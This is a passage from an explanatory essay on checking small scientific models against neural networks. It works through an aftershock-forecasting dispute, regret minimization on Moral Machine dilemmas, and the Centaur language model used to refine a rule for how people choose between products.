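|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.71 | 2.46 | 0.045 | 4.3% |
| 100 km | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.0045 | 0.4% |

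The published precision is consistent with this. Only 5.4% of the cells where the distance formula's output exceeded 0.5 contained an aftershock. Mignan and Broccardo got the same precision from the stress formula and from their own copy of the network. AUC can be high even when precision is this low, because it compares positive cells with negative ones and is unaffected by how rare the positive ones are. The correction doesn't change the AUC either, because it preserves the ranking of the cells.

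### What the equal scores leave open

*Nature*, which had published the network, printed a version of Mignan and Broccardo's criticism in October 2019 with a reply by Meade. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade wrote that a simpler model's close match to the network was "a core result of our paper". That is fair about the stress formula, since the original paper had reported both the 98% match and the scores of the stress quantities. The distance formula is a different problem because it gets the same score without the physics that the network was supposed to have identified.

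Stress and distance are correlated inputs. The stress change shrinks with distance from the fault and, in the elastic theory used to calculate it, grows in proportion to the slip. The fitted coefficients show how close the two ideas are. Since 2.32 is twice 1.16, the distance formula can also be written as

z = 10.18 + 1.16 log₁₀(d/r²)

The model ranks cells by a single number, the slip divided by the square of the distance. A physicist could read that number as a crude estimate of the stress change, one that ignores direction.

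The scores fit two explanations, or a mixture of them. Permanent stress changes may trigger aftershocks, in which case distance predicts them because it is correlated with stress. Or something else that weakens with distance, such as the shaking from passing seismic waves, may trigger them, and the calculated stress predicts them because of that same correlation.

Mignan and Broccardo argue in their review that removing the signs from the stress components removes most of the directional information and leaves mainly distance and a scale set by the slip. This explains why the models score alike, but it does not establish which quantity matters in the crust.

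The distance formula's lead of 0.01 doesn't help decide between the two small models either. The test set contained 57 slip models but only about 30 different earthquakes, and the cells around one earthquake are not independent. Scores for single earthquakes differ by as much as 0.19, so a different choice of test earthquakes could easily reverse the lead.

Mignan told Synced that Meade's reply "dismisses Occam's razor", the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. Simplicity is a good reason to use the distance formula for forecasting, since it needs no assumptions about the stiffness of the rock. But a simple stand-in for a cause can predict as well as the cause itself. The review also favours distance and slip because they can be measured, whereas stress has to be calculated. However, both came from the same database of slip models, which geophysicists infer from seismic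 and other records, so they also depend on modelling assumptions.

### The complaint of data leakage

*Stand Up for Best Practices* (Shah, 2019) accused the aftershock study of data leakage. Researchers at Princeton University describe this error as testing a model on the same data it was trained on, or on similar data, which exaggerates its accuracy. Shah, a data scientist, had rerun the analysis and found a much higher AUC on the test earthquakes than on the training ones, whereas models usually score higher on their training data.

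*Nature* decided in January 2019 that no correction was needed, because DeVries and colleagues were mainly interested in insight into the natural world, not in "details of the algorithm design". According to Synced, DeVries and Meade told the journal that they were earthquake scientists who had set out to gain insight into aftershock patterns and had done so. Neither statement settles whether data leaked. Leakage would matter even for their purpose, because a network's forecasts are a poor guide to physics if its score is inflated.

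DeVries and colleagues split the data by earthquake, which prevented slip models of the same earthquake from appearing in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring earthquakes could still cause an overlap. The data included the İzmit and Düzce earthquakes, which struck adjoining parts of a Turkish fault in August and November 1999. An aftershock near both in early 2000 would count for each of them, and a random split could put one earthquake in the training set and the other in the test set. This overlap would probably help the network little, because its inputs did not include a cell's location and the same cell had different stress values for each earthquake.

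An easy test set is a more likely explanation than leakage for a test score above the training score, because there were only about 30 test earthquakes, of very unequal difficulty. Leakage normally raises the test score towards the training score, not past it. The higher test score also counts against Mignan's remark to Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", because an overfitted model does worse on new data than on its training data.

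The small models provide the best check on leakage. The maximum shear stress scored 0.847 on the test earthquakes without being fitted to the training data, so training on leaked data can't have produced that score. Leakage could account for at most the network's lead of 0.002. However, the test earthquakes were probably not fully held out, because the 2017 study had already ranked the stress quantities on more than 100,000 pairs of mainshocks and aftershocks, very likely including many from the same earthquakes.

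In other studies, leakage has changed the conclusion. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, the only four that claimed more complex models beat logistic regression. In *Retraction Note* (Yavas, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on predicting earthquakes in Los Angeles. The paper's high accuracy depended on splitting time-series data inappropriately, and the results did not hold up when earlier data were used to predict later data. Yavas disagrees with the retraction.

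### Places where stress and distance disagree

To separate the explanations, researchers need places where the models make different predictions.

| Places compared | Stress formula | Distance formula | Coulomb criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally far from the same fault, with stress changes of different size | More aftershocks where the change is larger | No difference | Depends on the sign of the change |
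| Equally far, with changes of equal size but opposite effect on nearby faults | No difference | No difference | Aftershocks where ΔCS is positive, very few where it is negative |
| Stress changes of equal size at different distances | No difference | More aftershocks in the nearer place | Depends on the sign of the change |

Researchers could make the comparison in the top row with the existing data by sorting the cells around each earthquake into narrow bands of distance and calculating the AUC within each band. The distance formula would score about 0.5 in each band, because it gives nearly the same output to every cell in the band. If the stress formula scored clearly higher, stress would contain information that distance does not. Even then, the calculated stress might be a proxy for something else, such as the strength of the shaking in different directions.

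Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020), in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?*, found some evidence in favour of stress. They used 289 slip models from the same database and scored how well each method estimated the number of aftershocks, whereas the earlier tests scored only predictions of whether there were any. Simple stress quantities did better than the distance formula, possibly because a stress calculation uses the whole pattern of slip along the fault, while the distance formula uses only the average. A distance formula that gave more weight to the parts that slipped most might do as well.

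Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, speculated that the Coulomb criterion would also reach about 0.85 if the mainshock were assumed to release all the stress in the region. Sharma and colleagues tried other refinements to its calculation, including more realistic assumptions about the faults on which aftershocks occur, but the simple stress quantities still ranked higher. However, *The predictive skills of elastic Coulomb rate-and-state aftershock forecasts* (2020) notes that Coulomb forecasts that include variations in the faults and stresses have performed about as well as standard statistical ones. The criterion's score of 0.583 is therefore a low baseline for Coulomb models.

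Stress shadows offer another test. Toda, Stein and colleagues explain in *Aftershocks halted by static stress shadows* (2012) that both permanent stress changes and passing waves can trigger earthquakes near a mainshock, but only permanent changes can create a shadow. Hardebeck and Harris looked for aftershocks in the shadows of two earthquakes more recent than the network's data, Kumamoto in Japan (2016) and Ridgecrest in California (2019). They counted 355 and 285 in the first two weeks, while a Coulomb model predicted at most 7 (*Aftershocks in Stress Shadows are Inconsistent with Modeled Static Coulomb Stress Changes*, 2025). Errors in the calculation, unusual faults and triggering by earlier aftershocks, among other explanations, could account for only about half of them.

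The size of the discrepancy depends on where the shadow is drawn. When Hardebeck and Harris instead chose the cells with the fewest aftershocks, up to the size of a typical modelled shadow, those cells still contained 8 aftershocks for Kumamoto and 116 for Ridgecrest. There is also evidence for shadows in a map by the earthquake news site Temblor, which shows fewer aftershocks than earlier background earthquakes in the shadows of the two large 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye.

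Aftershocks in stress shadows suggest that the Coulomb criterion is incomplete, but they don't help choose between the two small models, because both ignore the sign of the stress change and so predict aftershocks there. The distribution of these aftershocks is more informative. In *Earthquakes in the shadows*, Hardebeck and Harris (2022) found that they become rarer as a power of distance and occur in a burst over the first few days, as expected if passing seismic waves triggered them. They estimated that waves trigger about 34% of all aftershocks and permanent stress changes about 66%. If so, distance predicts aftershocks partly because it correlates with permanent stress changes and partly because it correlates with shaking.

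*Stress Shadows in Physics-based Forecasts of Aftershock Locations* (Hardebeck and Harris, 2025) describes a combined model that uses Coulomb stress outside the stress shadows and a decline with distance inside them. This model forecast past aftershocks better than permanent stress alone.

In *Assessing the predicting power of GPS data for aftershocks forecasting*, Schimmenti, Petrillo and colleagues (2023) trained a new network on ground movements measured by GPS after 48 Japanese earthquakes before 2015, then tested it on 19 later ones. Its AUC was 0.7. This can't be compared directly with 0.85, because the network had to forecast only aftershocks above magnitude 4, within 45 days and excluding the first day. The original models could also be tested on later earthquakes. Their aftershock records end in November 2012, so researchers could score the original network and both formulas, exactly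 as published, on the large earthquakes since then, with a separate score for each band of distance.

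## Moral dilemmas: improving a small model until it catches up with a neural network

Psychologists can test their models by putting new questions to people at any time, whereas seismologists must wait for earthquakes. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used a neural network to find what a small model of moral choices was missing. They added features to the small model until it scored almost the same as the network, then tested three of the patterns they had found on new participants.

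The choices came from the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The player decides whether the car stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The game has 20 types of character, including children, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and some dilemmas have a crossing signal that shows which group is crossing illegally. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians.

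Their surrogate is a choice model, a standard tool in economics and psychology. It gives each side a value:

value = sum of the weights of the characters on that side + sum of the weights of the moral principles that apply to it

The probability that a person saves the left side is then

P(left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

Two sides with equal values get 50% each, and a side that leads by 1 gets 73%. The starting version has 22 weights. Twenty are for the characters, one penalises a side that the car would have to swerve to save, and one penalises a side that is crossing illegally.

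The reference model is a neural network with 42 inputs, which describe the characters on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. It has three hidden layers of 32 units each and about 3,500 parameters. The researchers fitted the network and the surrogate to people's choices in about 80% of the dilemmas and tested both on the rest. The network influenced which features the researchers added to the surrogate, but the surrogate's weights were always fitted to people's choices.

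### Learning curves that cross

Agrawal and colleagues trained both models on samples of different sizes. The surrogate predicted well from small samples, and its scores hardly changed as the samples grew. The network started out worse, kept improving and eventually overtook it. In a preliminary version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the network's performance levelled off above about 100,000 choices, and by then it was ahead of the surrogate.

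A model with 22 weights needs few examples to estimate them, so it soon gets as good as its form allows. In this form, each character adds a fixed amount to its side, whoever is on the other side, so the model cannot express a rule such as "save people before pets, even if the people are crossing illegally". The network can express such a rule but needs many examples to learn it.

Once the curves cross, it is clear that the surrogate has levelled off below the best possible performance. Both models receive the same information about each dilemma, and the network predicts unseen dilemmas better, so people's choices must contain some regularity that the surrogate leaves out. The curves do not show what that regularity is. The network's lead is a minimum estimate of how much the surrogate misses, because the network may also have levelled off too early, as Charton's did with greatest common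 divisors. A psychologist with only a few thousand choices would have seen the surrogate ahead and had no reason to look for anything more.

### Why the comparison is with the network

The usual way to improve a model is to list the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data and look for a pattern. But in a large collection of dilemmas, many of the largest differences are due to noise in the answers. Agrawal and colleagues therefore listed the dilemmas where the small model's predictions were furthest from the network's. They call this "scientific regret minimization" because it focuses on errors that a better model could have avoided.

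Let f be the true function that the researchers want to know, here the share of people who would save the left side in each dilemma. Let g be the surrogate's prediction and f̂ the network's. An observed answer is y = f + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². The mean squared difference between the data and the surrogate is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term is the surrogate's true error. The second would remain even if the surrogate were perfect. If the network's prediction replaces the data, f̂ − g can be written as (f − g) + (f̂ − f), and squaring this gives

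E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

The noise in the answers has gone, but the network's own errors, f̂ − f, have taken its place. The comparison with the network adds less to the true error than the comparison with the data if

2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ²

More training data reduces the network's errors but not σ², so the condition should hold once the dataset is large enough. In a simulation with a known curve and artificial noise, the differences from the network became the better guide once the network's error fell below the noise. With real data nobody knows f, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the condition held once the network outperformed the surrogate.

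They write that under this condition the differences from the network correlate better with the surrogate's true errors. This is true if the two models' errors are unrelated, which makes the middle term zero, but it is not always true. If the network made exactly the same mistakes as the surrogate, f̂ would equal g and the left side of the condition would be negative. The condition would hold, but the comparison would reveal no errors. The method can find only those errors of the surrogate that the network does not share.

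The advantage also depends on how many people answered a dilemma. The variance of the observed share is σ²/n for n independent answers. If the true share is 30%, the standard error is 14 percentage points with 10 answers but only 0.9 points with 2,541. One dilemma near the top of the researchers' list had 2,541 answers. Its observed share was 30.1%, which was probably closer to the truth than the network's prediction of 27.2%. The network is most useful for dilemmas with few answers, or with answers that are wrong for some other reason.

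### The dilemma with 649 answers

The largest difference between the surrogate and the data came from a dilemma in which the car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill the four people. The surrogate predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%.

Agrawal and colleagues checked which was right by looking at similar dilemmas, in which the car was heading towards any combination of these four types of people, an equal number of pets was in the other lane and there was no crossing signal. In each of the 44 others with at least 50 answers, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants let the people die. A researcher who trusted the raw data would have tried to explain a preference for pets that appeared in only one of the 45 dilemmas.

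The 99.4% that Agrawal and colleagues call noise cannot be ordinary sampling noise. If the true share were 17%, the standard error with 649 independent answers would be 1.5 points, which puts the observed share more than 50 standard errors away. There are also suspiciously many answers. The supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how the game drew its characters at random. By those rules, this exact mix of eight characters should have come up only about 70 times in all 40 million decisions, even counting every position of the car and every crossing signal. Automated or duplicated answers are a likely explanation, since players could repeat the game without limit. The formula for σ² does not describe errors of this kind, but the network also learned from similar dilemmas, so these errors need not have much effect on its prediction.

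If people did treat one mix of characters differently, a network that generalizes from similar dilemmas could also smooth over that real exception, and the surrogate would then never be corrected. The check against the 44 other dilemmas is therefore as important as the network's prediction.

In the first round, the raw data would still have been somewhat useful. In three of the five dilemmas where the surrogate differed most from the data, the observed shares were within 8 points of the network's predictions, so the surrogate's errors there were real. In later rounds, the same few suspicious dilemmas stayed at the top of the list of differences from the data. One of them had 1,124 answers, all for the same side, although the network predicted a split of 44% to 56%. The list of differences from the network changed each round and kept suggesting new features.

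### Four rounds of added features

The first list began with dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and a pet was crossing legally in the other lane. Most participants saved the person, but the surrogate predicted that they would save the pet, because its combined penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a person and a pet. The researchers added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. Further down the list, they found a similar pattern for old and young people.

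| Model | What the researchers added | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character weights only | | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Starting surrogate | Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1 | Six types of dilemma, such as humans against animals | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2 | Finer types, such as criminals against animals | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3 | Combinations of a type with the signal or the car's position | 0.764 | 0.829 |
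| Round 4 | Combinations of all three | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | | 0.768 | 0.833 |

With about 3 million test choices, the standard error of an accuracy is about 0.02 percentage points if the choices are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains of 0.4 points. However, the researchers stopped revising the surrogate when its scores were as close as possible to the network's. The test scores therefore helped decide its final form, which makes the tie slightly weaker evidence that the surrogate predicts as well as the network.

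The number of weights also grew, from 22 to 211, but a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues counts against the idea that extra weights alone raised the scores. They gave a statistical program 1,562 features, consisting of the starting features and many two- and three-way combinations, and let it discard those that did not matter. It kept 181 and reached an accuracy of 0.758 and an AUC of 0.819, both lower than the surrogate's after one round. The choice of features clearly mattered. A label such as "humans against animals" depends on all the characters on both sides, which combinations of two or three inputs cannot capture.

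It is less certain that the new features describe how people think. Only two of the six types in round 1 came from the list of errors. The researchers took the other four from the game's design, since its creators had built 12 of every 13 dilemmas around these six contrasts. Players never saw the labels, and the labels could improve predictions for more than one reason. For example, in the surrogate, five adults count five times as much as one. If people respond less strongly to numbers than that, a label for dilemmas with more people on one side could correct the error without being a principle that anyone applies.

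The network probably used something equivalent to the labels. When Agrawal and colleagues added the six types to its inputs, it improved on small samples but not on large ones, which suggests that it could learn them from enough data. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the network's scores, not its internal activity.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the final surrogate as entirely interpretable because they can list every feature and its weight, but the individual weights are hard to interpret. A dog has almost the same weight as a man (0.333 and 0.339), and the difference in how people value them appears in separate features for humans against animals, some of which are redundant. One feature marks the side with the humans, another marks humans in the car's path, and a third marks animals in its path. The first always equals the second minus the third, so many different sets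 of weights give identical predictions, and only the combined effect of these features has a clear meaning. The published weights follow the same arithmetic (1.034 is 0.828 plus 0.207, apart from rounding), which suggests that the fitting program, not the data, determined how to divide the effect among them.

The equal accuracies of 76.8% do not establish high fidelity either. By the calculation used for the library's two models, the surrogate and the network could agree on anywhere from 54% to 100% of choices. The published error lists give some idea of the true agreement. Among dilemmas with at least 100 answers, the largest difference between the two predictions fell from 43 percentage points in the first list to 28 in the last. In all five dilemmas on the last list, the surrogate predicted that a majority would let the left side die, while the network predicted about 30% and the observed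 shares were between 27% and 32%. So the network still had information that the surrogate lacked, despite their equal accuracy.

### How complete is the surrogate?

Matching the network's performance does not show how much better any model could do. Agrawal and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 0.804 for accuracy and 0.890 for AUC with a lookup table that predicts the majority answer for each dilemma. However, they scored the table on the same answers they had used to fill it.

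Scoring a table on its own answers inflates its score most when a dilemma has few answers. Suppose people are equally divided on every dilemma, so no model can be right more than 50% of the time. A table scored this way would appear to be right 100% of the time with one answer per dilemma, 75% with three, 62% with ten and 54% with a hundred. The Moral Machine had about 26 million possible dilemmas of its six main types, so many of them had very few answers. One dilemma in 13 was completely random, drawn from more than 14 billion possibilities, and such dilemmas almost never recur. If they also make up a thirteenth of the pedestrian dilemmas, and a good model is right on 77% of them, the table's perfect score on them accounts for about 1.8 of the 3.6 points between the network and the upper bound.

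On average, a table scored this way does at least as well as the best possible model, so the true ceiling for these inputs should lie between the network's 76.8% and the table's 80.4%.

Completeness, the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that a model closes, comes from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. One of their examples uses 8,906 answers from students who said how much certain money they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The mean squared error was 103.81 for the baseline, which assumes that people value a lottery at its average payout. It was 67.38 for prospect theory, a model from psychology with four parameters, and 65.58 for a lookup table. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

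(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95%

Most of the error of 67 comes from disagreement between people, which no model could predict from the lottery alone. The table's error is a good estimate of the lowest error a model could achieve here, because each lottery had about 178 answers and the researchers scored the table on held-out ones.

The same calculation for the moral surrogates, with accuracy converted to error, gives very different answers depending on the baseline and the ceiling.

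| Baseline | Ceiling | Starting surrogate | Final surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing (50%) | Network (76.8%) | 96% | 100% |
| Guessing (50%) | Lookup table (80.4%) | 84% | 88% |
| Character weights only (71.9%) | Network (76.8%) | 76% | 100% |
| Character weights only (71.9%) | Lookup table (80.4%) | 44% | 58% |
| Starting surrogate (75.6%) | Network (76.8%) | 0% | 100% |
| Starting surrogate (75.6%) | Lookup table (80.4%) | 0% | 25% |

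How much the four rounds of work improved the surrogate depends on the comparison and the measure. The starting surrogate was already nearly as good as the network relative to guessing, so the rounds added little on that scale. They closed the whole gap in accuracy between the starting surrogate and the network, but perhaps only a quarter of the gap between the starting surrogate and the ceiling. When measured by AUC instead, they closed 84% of the gap to the network.

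A fairer ceiling would require scoring the table on new answers, but this method also fails when answers are scarce. In another example, Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to invent sequences of eight coin flips and predicted the last flip from the first seven. With all 21,975 sequences, the table's error was 0.2441, slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting a probability of one half. With a tenth of the data, about 17 sequences per row, its error was 0.2592, worse than the baseline. For the Moral Machine, researchers could use only dilemmas with hundreds of answers, fill the table from half of the answers to each, and score it on the other half. This would give a ceiling only for those dilemmas, which mostly have few characters.

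Completeness also depends on the questions researchers ask. Fudenberg and colleagues tested one model of how people play unfamiliar games on several collections of games. It was 68% complete for one collection and 97% complete for another, in which one option was much better than the rest against an opponent who chose at random. The Moral Machine's designers determined its mix of dilemmas, so the same surrogate could give a different result on a different mix.

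A very flexible model can also reach high completeness by fitting almost any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* points out that testing on held-out data does not remove this problem, because researchers still fit the model's parameters to data of the same kind. When that study took parameters from earlier publications instead, prospect theory kept 66% of its completeness, while a rival theory called disappointment aversion kept 3%. A similar test of the moral surrogate would fix all 211 weights in advance and score the model on answers from a different group of people.

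### Three experiments with new participants

Agrawal and colleagues recruited new people to test particular patterns, not the whole surrogate. They preregistered three experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 2,086 participants online and excluded anyone who repeatedly chose to kill everyone when it was possible to save everyone. Each dilemma had 326 answers in the experiments on criminals and crossing signals and 489 in the one on children. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

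The surrogate needed a separate feature for dilemmas that pit criminals against animals, because players protected criminals less than other people. In the experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal less often than the other people in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was significant.

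This confirms that the pattern exists outside the Moral Machine data. It does not show that people stop treating criminals as human, which is how Agrawal and colleagues interpret the feature. A choice model that simply gave criminals a low weight would predict the same differences. They reply that their surrogate already had such a weight and still needed the extra feature. That argument depends on the original data, because the experiment included no choices between criminals and other people from which the weight could be estimated separately.

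Moral Machine players chose whether to save a child or an old person, sometimes with an adult added to each side. In the starting surrogate, the two adults cancel out. In the data, players saved the child's side less often with the adults present, by 11 to 13 percentage points if that side was crossing illegally and by at most 3 points otherwise. One explanation is that people excuse a child who breaks the rules, but not a child with an adult.

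The researchers predicted four significant differences, all for illegal crossing, and eight non-significant ones. They were right about three of the four and seven of the eight. The unexpected significant result is not very surprising, because if all eight effects were truly null, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 34%. The predicted difference that was not significant is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers had chosen the sample size to have a 95% chance of detecting each effect at the size seen in the Moral Machine, but the measured differences for illegal crossing were only 5 to 8 points.

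The three apparent successes may also run in the wrong direction. In the published table of results, participants saved the child's side more often with an adult present, for example 71% of the time compared with 64%, which is the reverse of both the Moral Machine data and the description in the paper's text. The column headings may be swapped, but if they are correct, the three results contradict the hypothesis. The significance tests cannot settle this, because they measure only whether two percentages differ. The researchers have posted the data online, so others can check.

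The last experiment tested the effect of a missing crossing signal in dilemmas between a man and a woman, or between a large person and an athlete. The researchers predicted that, with no signal, participants would treat a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but would treat a woman or an athlete as halfway between legal and illegal. All eight predictions were correct. Without a signal, participants saved the man or large person 14% to 19% of the time, while the halfway points between the legal and illegal cases were 25% to 27%. For the woman or athlete, the rates differed from the halfway points by at most 5 percentage points, and the differences were not significant.

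Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people use the missing signal as an excuse to save the person they already prefer. But the choice model's S-shaped formula could produce the same result without this reasoning. Suppose participants save a man in the car's path 14% of the time without a signal, and crossing legally multiplies the odds of saving him by 5.5 while crossing illegally divides them by 5.5. The two probabilities are then 47% and 3%, which average 25%, as observed. For a woman saved 55% of the time without a signal, the same factor gives 87% and 18%, which average 53%. That is too close to 55% for an experiment of this size to detect the difference. Comparing odds instead of percentages would show whether there is any effect that the formula doesn't explain.

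The experiments provide evidence that a held-out score cannot, because they collected answers from new people and tested predictions that the researchers had made in advance, two of which failed. The test dilemmas had the same players and suspicious answers as the training data. But all three experiments used the game's own tool to draw the dilemmas, so they do not show whether people would make the same choices if asked differently.

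The new participants also saved a criminal instead of a dog more often than the original players had. Depending on the signal and the car's position, they did so 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 37% to 56% in the Moral Machine. Both groups treated criminals worse than other people, but a surrogate fitted to the Moral Machine would have underestimated how often the new participants saved criminals. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the patterns recurred, but did not report how well either model predicted the new percentages. They also relied on human judgement to find patterns in the errors, a step that *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) later automated with the help of a language model trained on human choices.

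## Choices between products: a one-line rule that matches a 70-billion-parameter model of human behaviour

Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of moral choices to train the network they used to find errors in their small model. Most psychology experiments produce far less data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with Centaur, a single large model trained on many experiments. They used it to improve a rule for how people choose between two products, in an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. The final rule has two adjustable numbers per person and scores as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two simple strategies instead of weighing all the evidence, but the rule's formula describes both kinds of behaviour.

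### Centaur

Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as plain text, starting with the instructions and then listing what the person saw and which key they pressed on each trial. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

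Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, who were held out of its training data. Its mean log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models, and it beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available. It also generalised to some changes in the experiments. Other researchers had rewritten a task about spaceships to use magic carpets instead. On that version, which was not in the training data, Centaur's loss was 0.51 and the specialised model's was 0.61.

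In these tests, Centaur predicted one response at a time and had access to all of the person's real earlier responses. Musslick (2025) points out that a model can do this well and still fail to produce plausible behaviour on its own. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own earlier responses in three experiments. In one of them, a repeated choice between two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8.

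### Four experts and two products

Benjamin Hilbig and Morten Moshagen published the product experiment in 2014. In each of 96 choices, participants said which of two fictitious products was better. Four experts had each approved or disapproved of each product. Participants also knew each expert's validity, which is how often the expert is right when approving only one of the two products. The validities were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%.

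Binz and colleagues began with three strategies from earlier research. Each gives a product a value by adding up the weights of the experts who approve it.

- **Weighted-additive** uses the validities as weights: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.
- **Equal weighting** counts the approvals, so every weight is 1.
- **Take the best** follows the most valid expert who prefers one product to the other. Weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have this effect, because each is larger than all the later ones combined.

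The model converts the two values into choice probabilities with the same formula as the moral choice model, except that it first multiplies both values by a number β, which measures how consistently the person follows the strategy. When β is 0, the person chooses at random.

Next, Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain the participants' behaviour. One of the explanations it gave caught their attention. It was a two-step rule in which people choose the product with more approvals and, if the numbers are equal, follow the most valid expert. As far as they knew, nobody had combined the two strategies in this way.

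They compared the rules using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × total log loss + 2 × number of fitted parameters

A lower AIC is better. The second term is a penalty for scoring a model on the data used to fit it. Adding a parameter improves the AIC only if it reduces the total log loss by more than 1.

The two-step rule had an AIC of 181.7, better than the three older strategies but far behind Centaur's 72.5. Binz and colleagues then used regret minimization, the method applied earlier to the moral dilemmas, with Centaur as the reference model. They listed the ten choices that Centaur predicted better than the rule by the widest margin. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product that had fewer approvals but had been approved by a more valid expert.

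The paper prints six of the ten. In one, experts 1 and 4 approve product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 approve product B. Expert 4 approves both, so the choice depends on whether expert 1 outweighs experts 2 and 3.

| Rule | Value for A from expert 1 | Value for B from experts 2 and 3 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9 | 1.5 | B |
| Equal weighting | 1 | 2 | B |
| Two-step rule | 1 | 2 | B |
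| Take the best | 1 | 0.75 | A |

The participant chose A. The other five printed choices reduce to the same comparison, sometimes with the products swapped, and the participants sided with expert 1 every time.

Binz and colleagues concluded that people do not switch between the two strategies as strictly as the two-step rule requires. They replaced it with a weighted average:

value = σ × (take-the-best value) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

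Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, fitted separately for each person along with β. The blended rule's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

### The blend is a weighted sum

The formula can be rearranged to show the weight each expert receives. For expert 2, take the best contributes 0.5σ and equal weighting contributes 1 − σ, which add up to 1 − 0.5σ. The same calculation for all four experts gives

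value = a₁ + (1 − 0.5σ)a₂ + (1 − 0.75σ)a₃ + (1 − 0.875σ)a₄

where each a is 1 if that expert approves the product and 0 otherwise. So the blend of two strategies is itself a weighted sum of the four ratings. A person who weighed every rating and gave less weight to less valid experts would fit this formula just as well as a person who combined two simpler strategies.

Binz and colleagues write that people rely on a combination of heuristics, "as opposed to following a weighted-additive strategy". Their comparison is evidence against the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but other weights are just as reasonable. If the experts make their errors independently, the statistically best weight for each expert is the logarithm of the odds of being right, which for expert 1 is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The table compares the weights after dividing each set by expert 1's weight.

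| Rule | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting (σ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted-additive | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Blend with σ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Blend with σ = 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Statistically best weights | 1 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Take the best (σ = 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The blend with σ = 0.8 is close to the best possible weighting. Someone with that value might be using two rough strategies or weighing the evidence almost perfectly.

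The formula also shows what σ has to be to explain the printed choices. For expert 1 to outweigh experts 2 and 3,

1 > (1 − 0.5σ) + (1 − 0.75σ) = 2 − 1.25σ

so σ must exceed 0.8. There are only five comparisons in which the product with fewer approvals can win, and each has its own threshold.

| Experts who prefer A | Experts who prefer B | The blend favours A if σ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 0.62 |
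| 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.94 |

If σ is between 0 and 0.62, the blended rule favours the same product as the two-step rule in every possible comparison, and the two differ only in confidence. If σ is above 0.94, the blended rule always favours the same product as take the best. A participant who regularly sided with expert 1 against experts 2 and 3 must have a σ above 0.8, so that person's choices would be nearly the same as those made by take the best.

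This allows another explanation, in which some participants count approvals, others follow the best expert, and nobody combines the two. The fitted values of σ would help to test this explanation, because they would cluster near the two ends of the range if it were correct. Binz and colleagues compared the rules person by person and estimated a probability of 0.83 that the blended rule is the most common in the group, which is moderate evidence against this explanation. Their comparison provides no evidence against weighing, because none of the candidate rules had freely adjustable weights.

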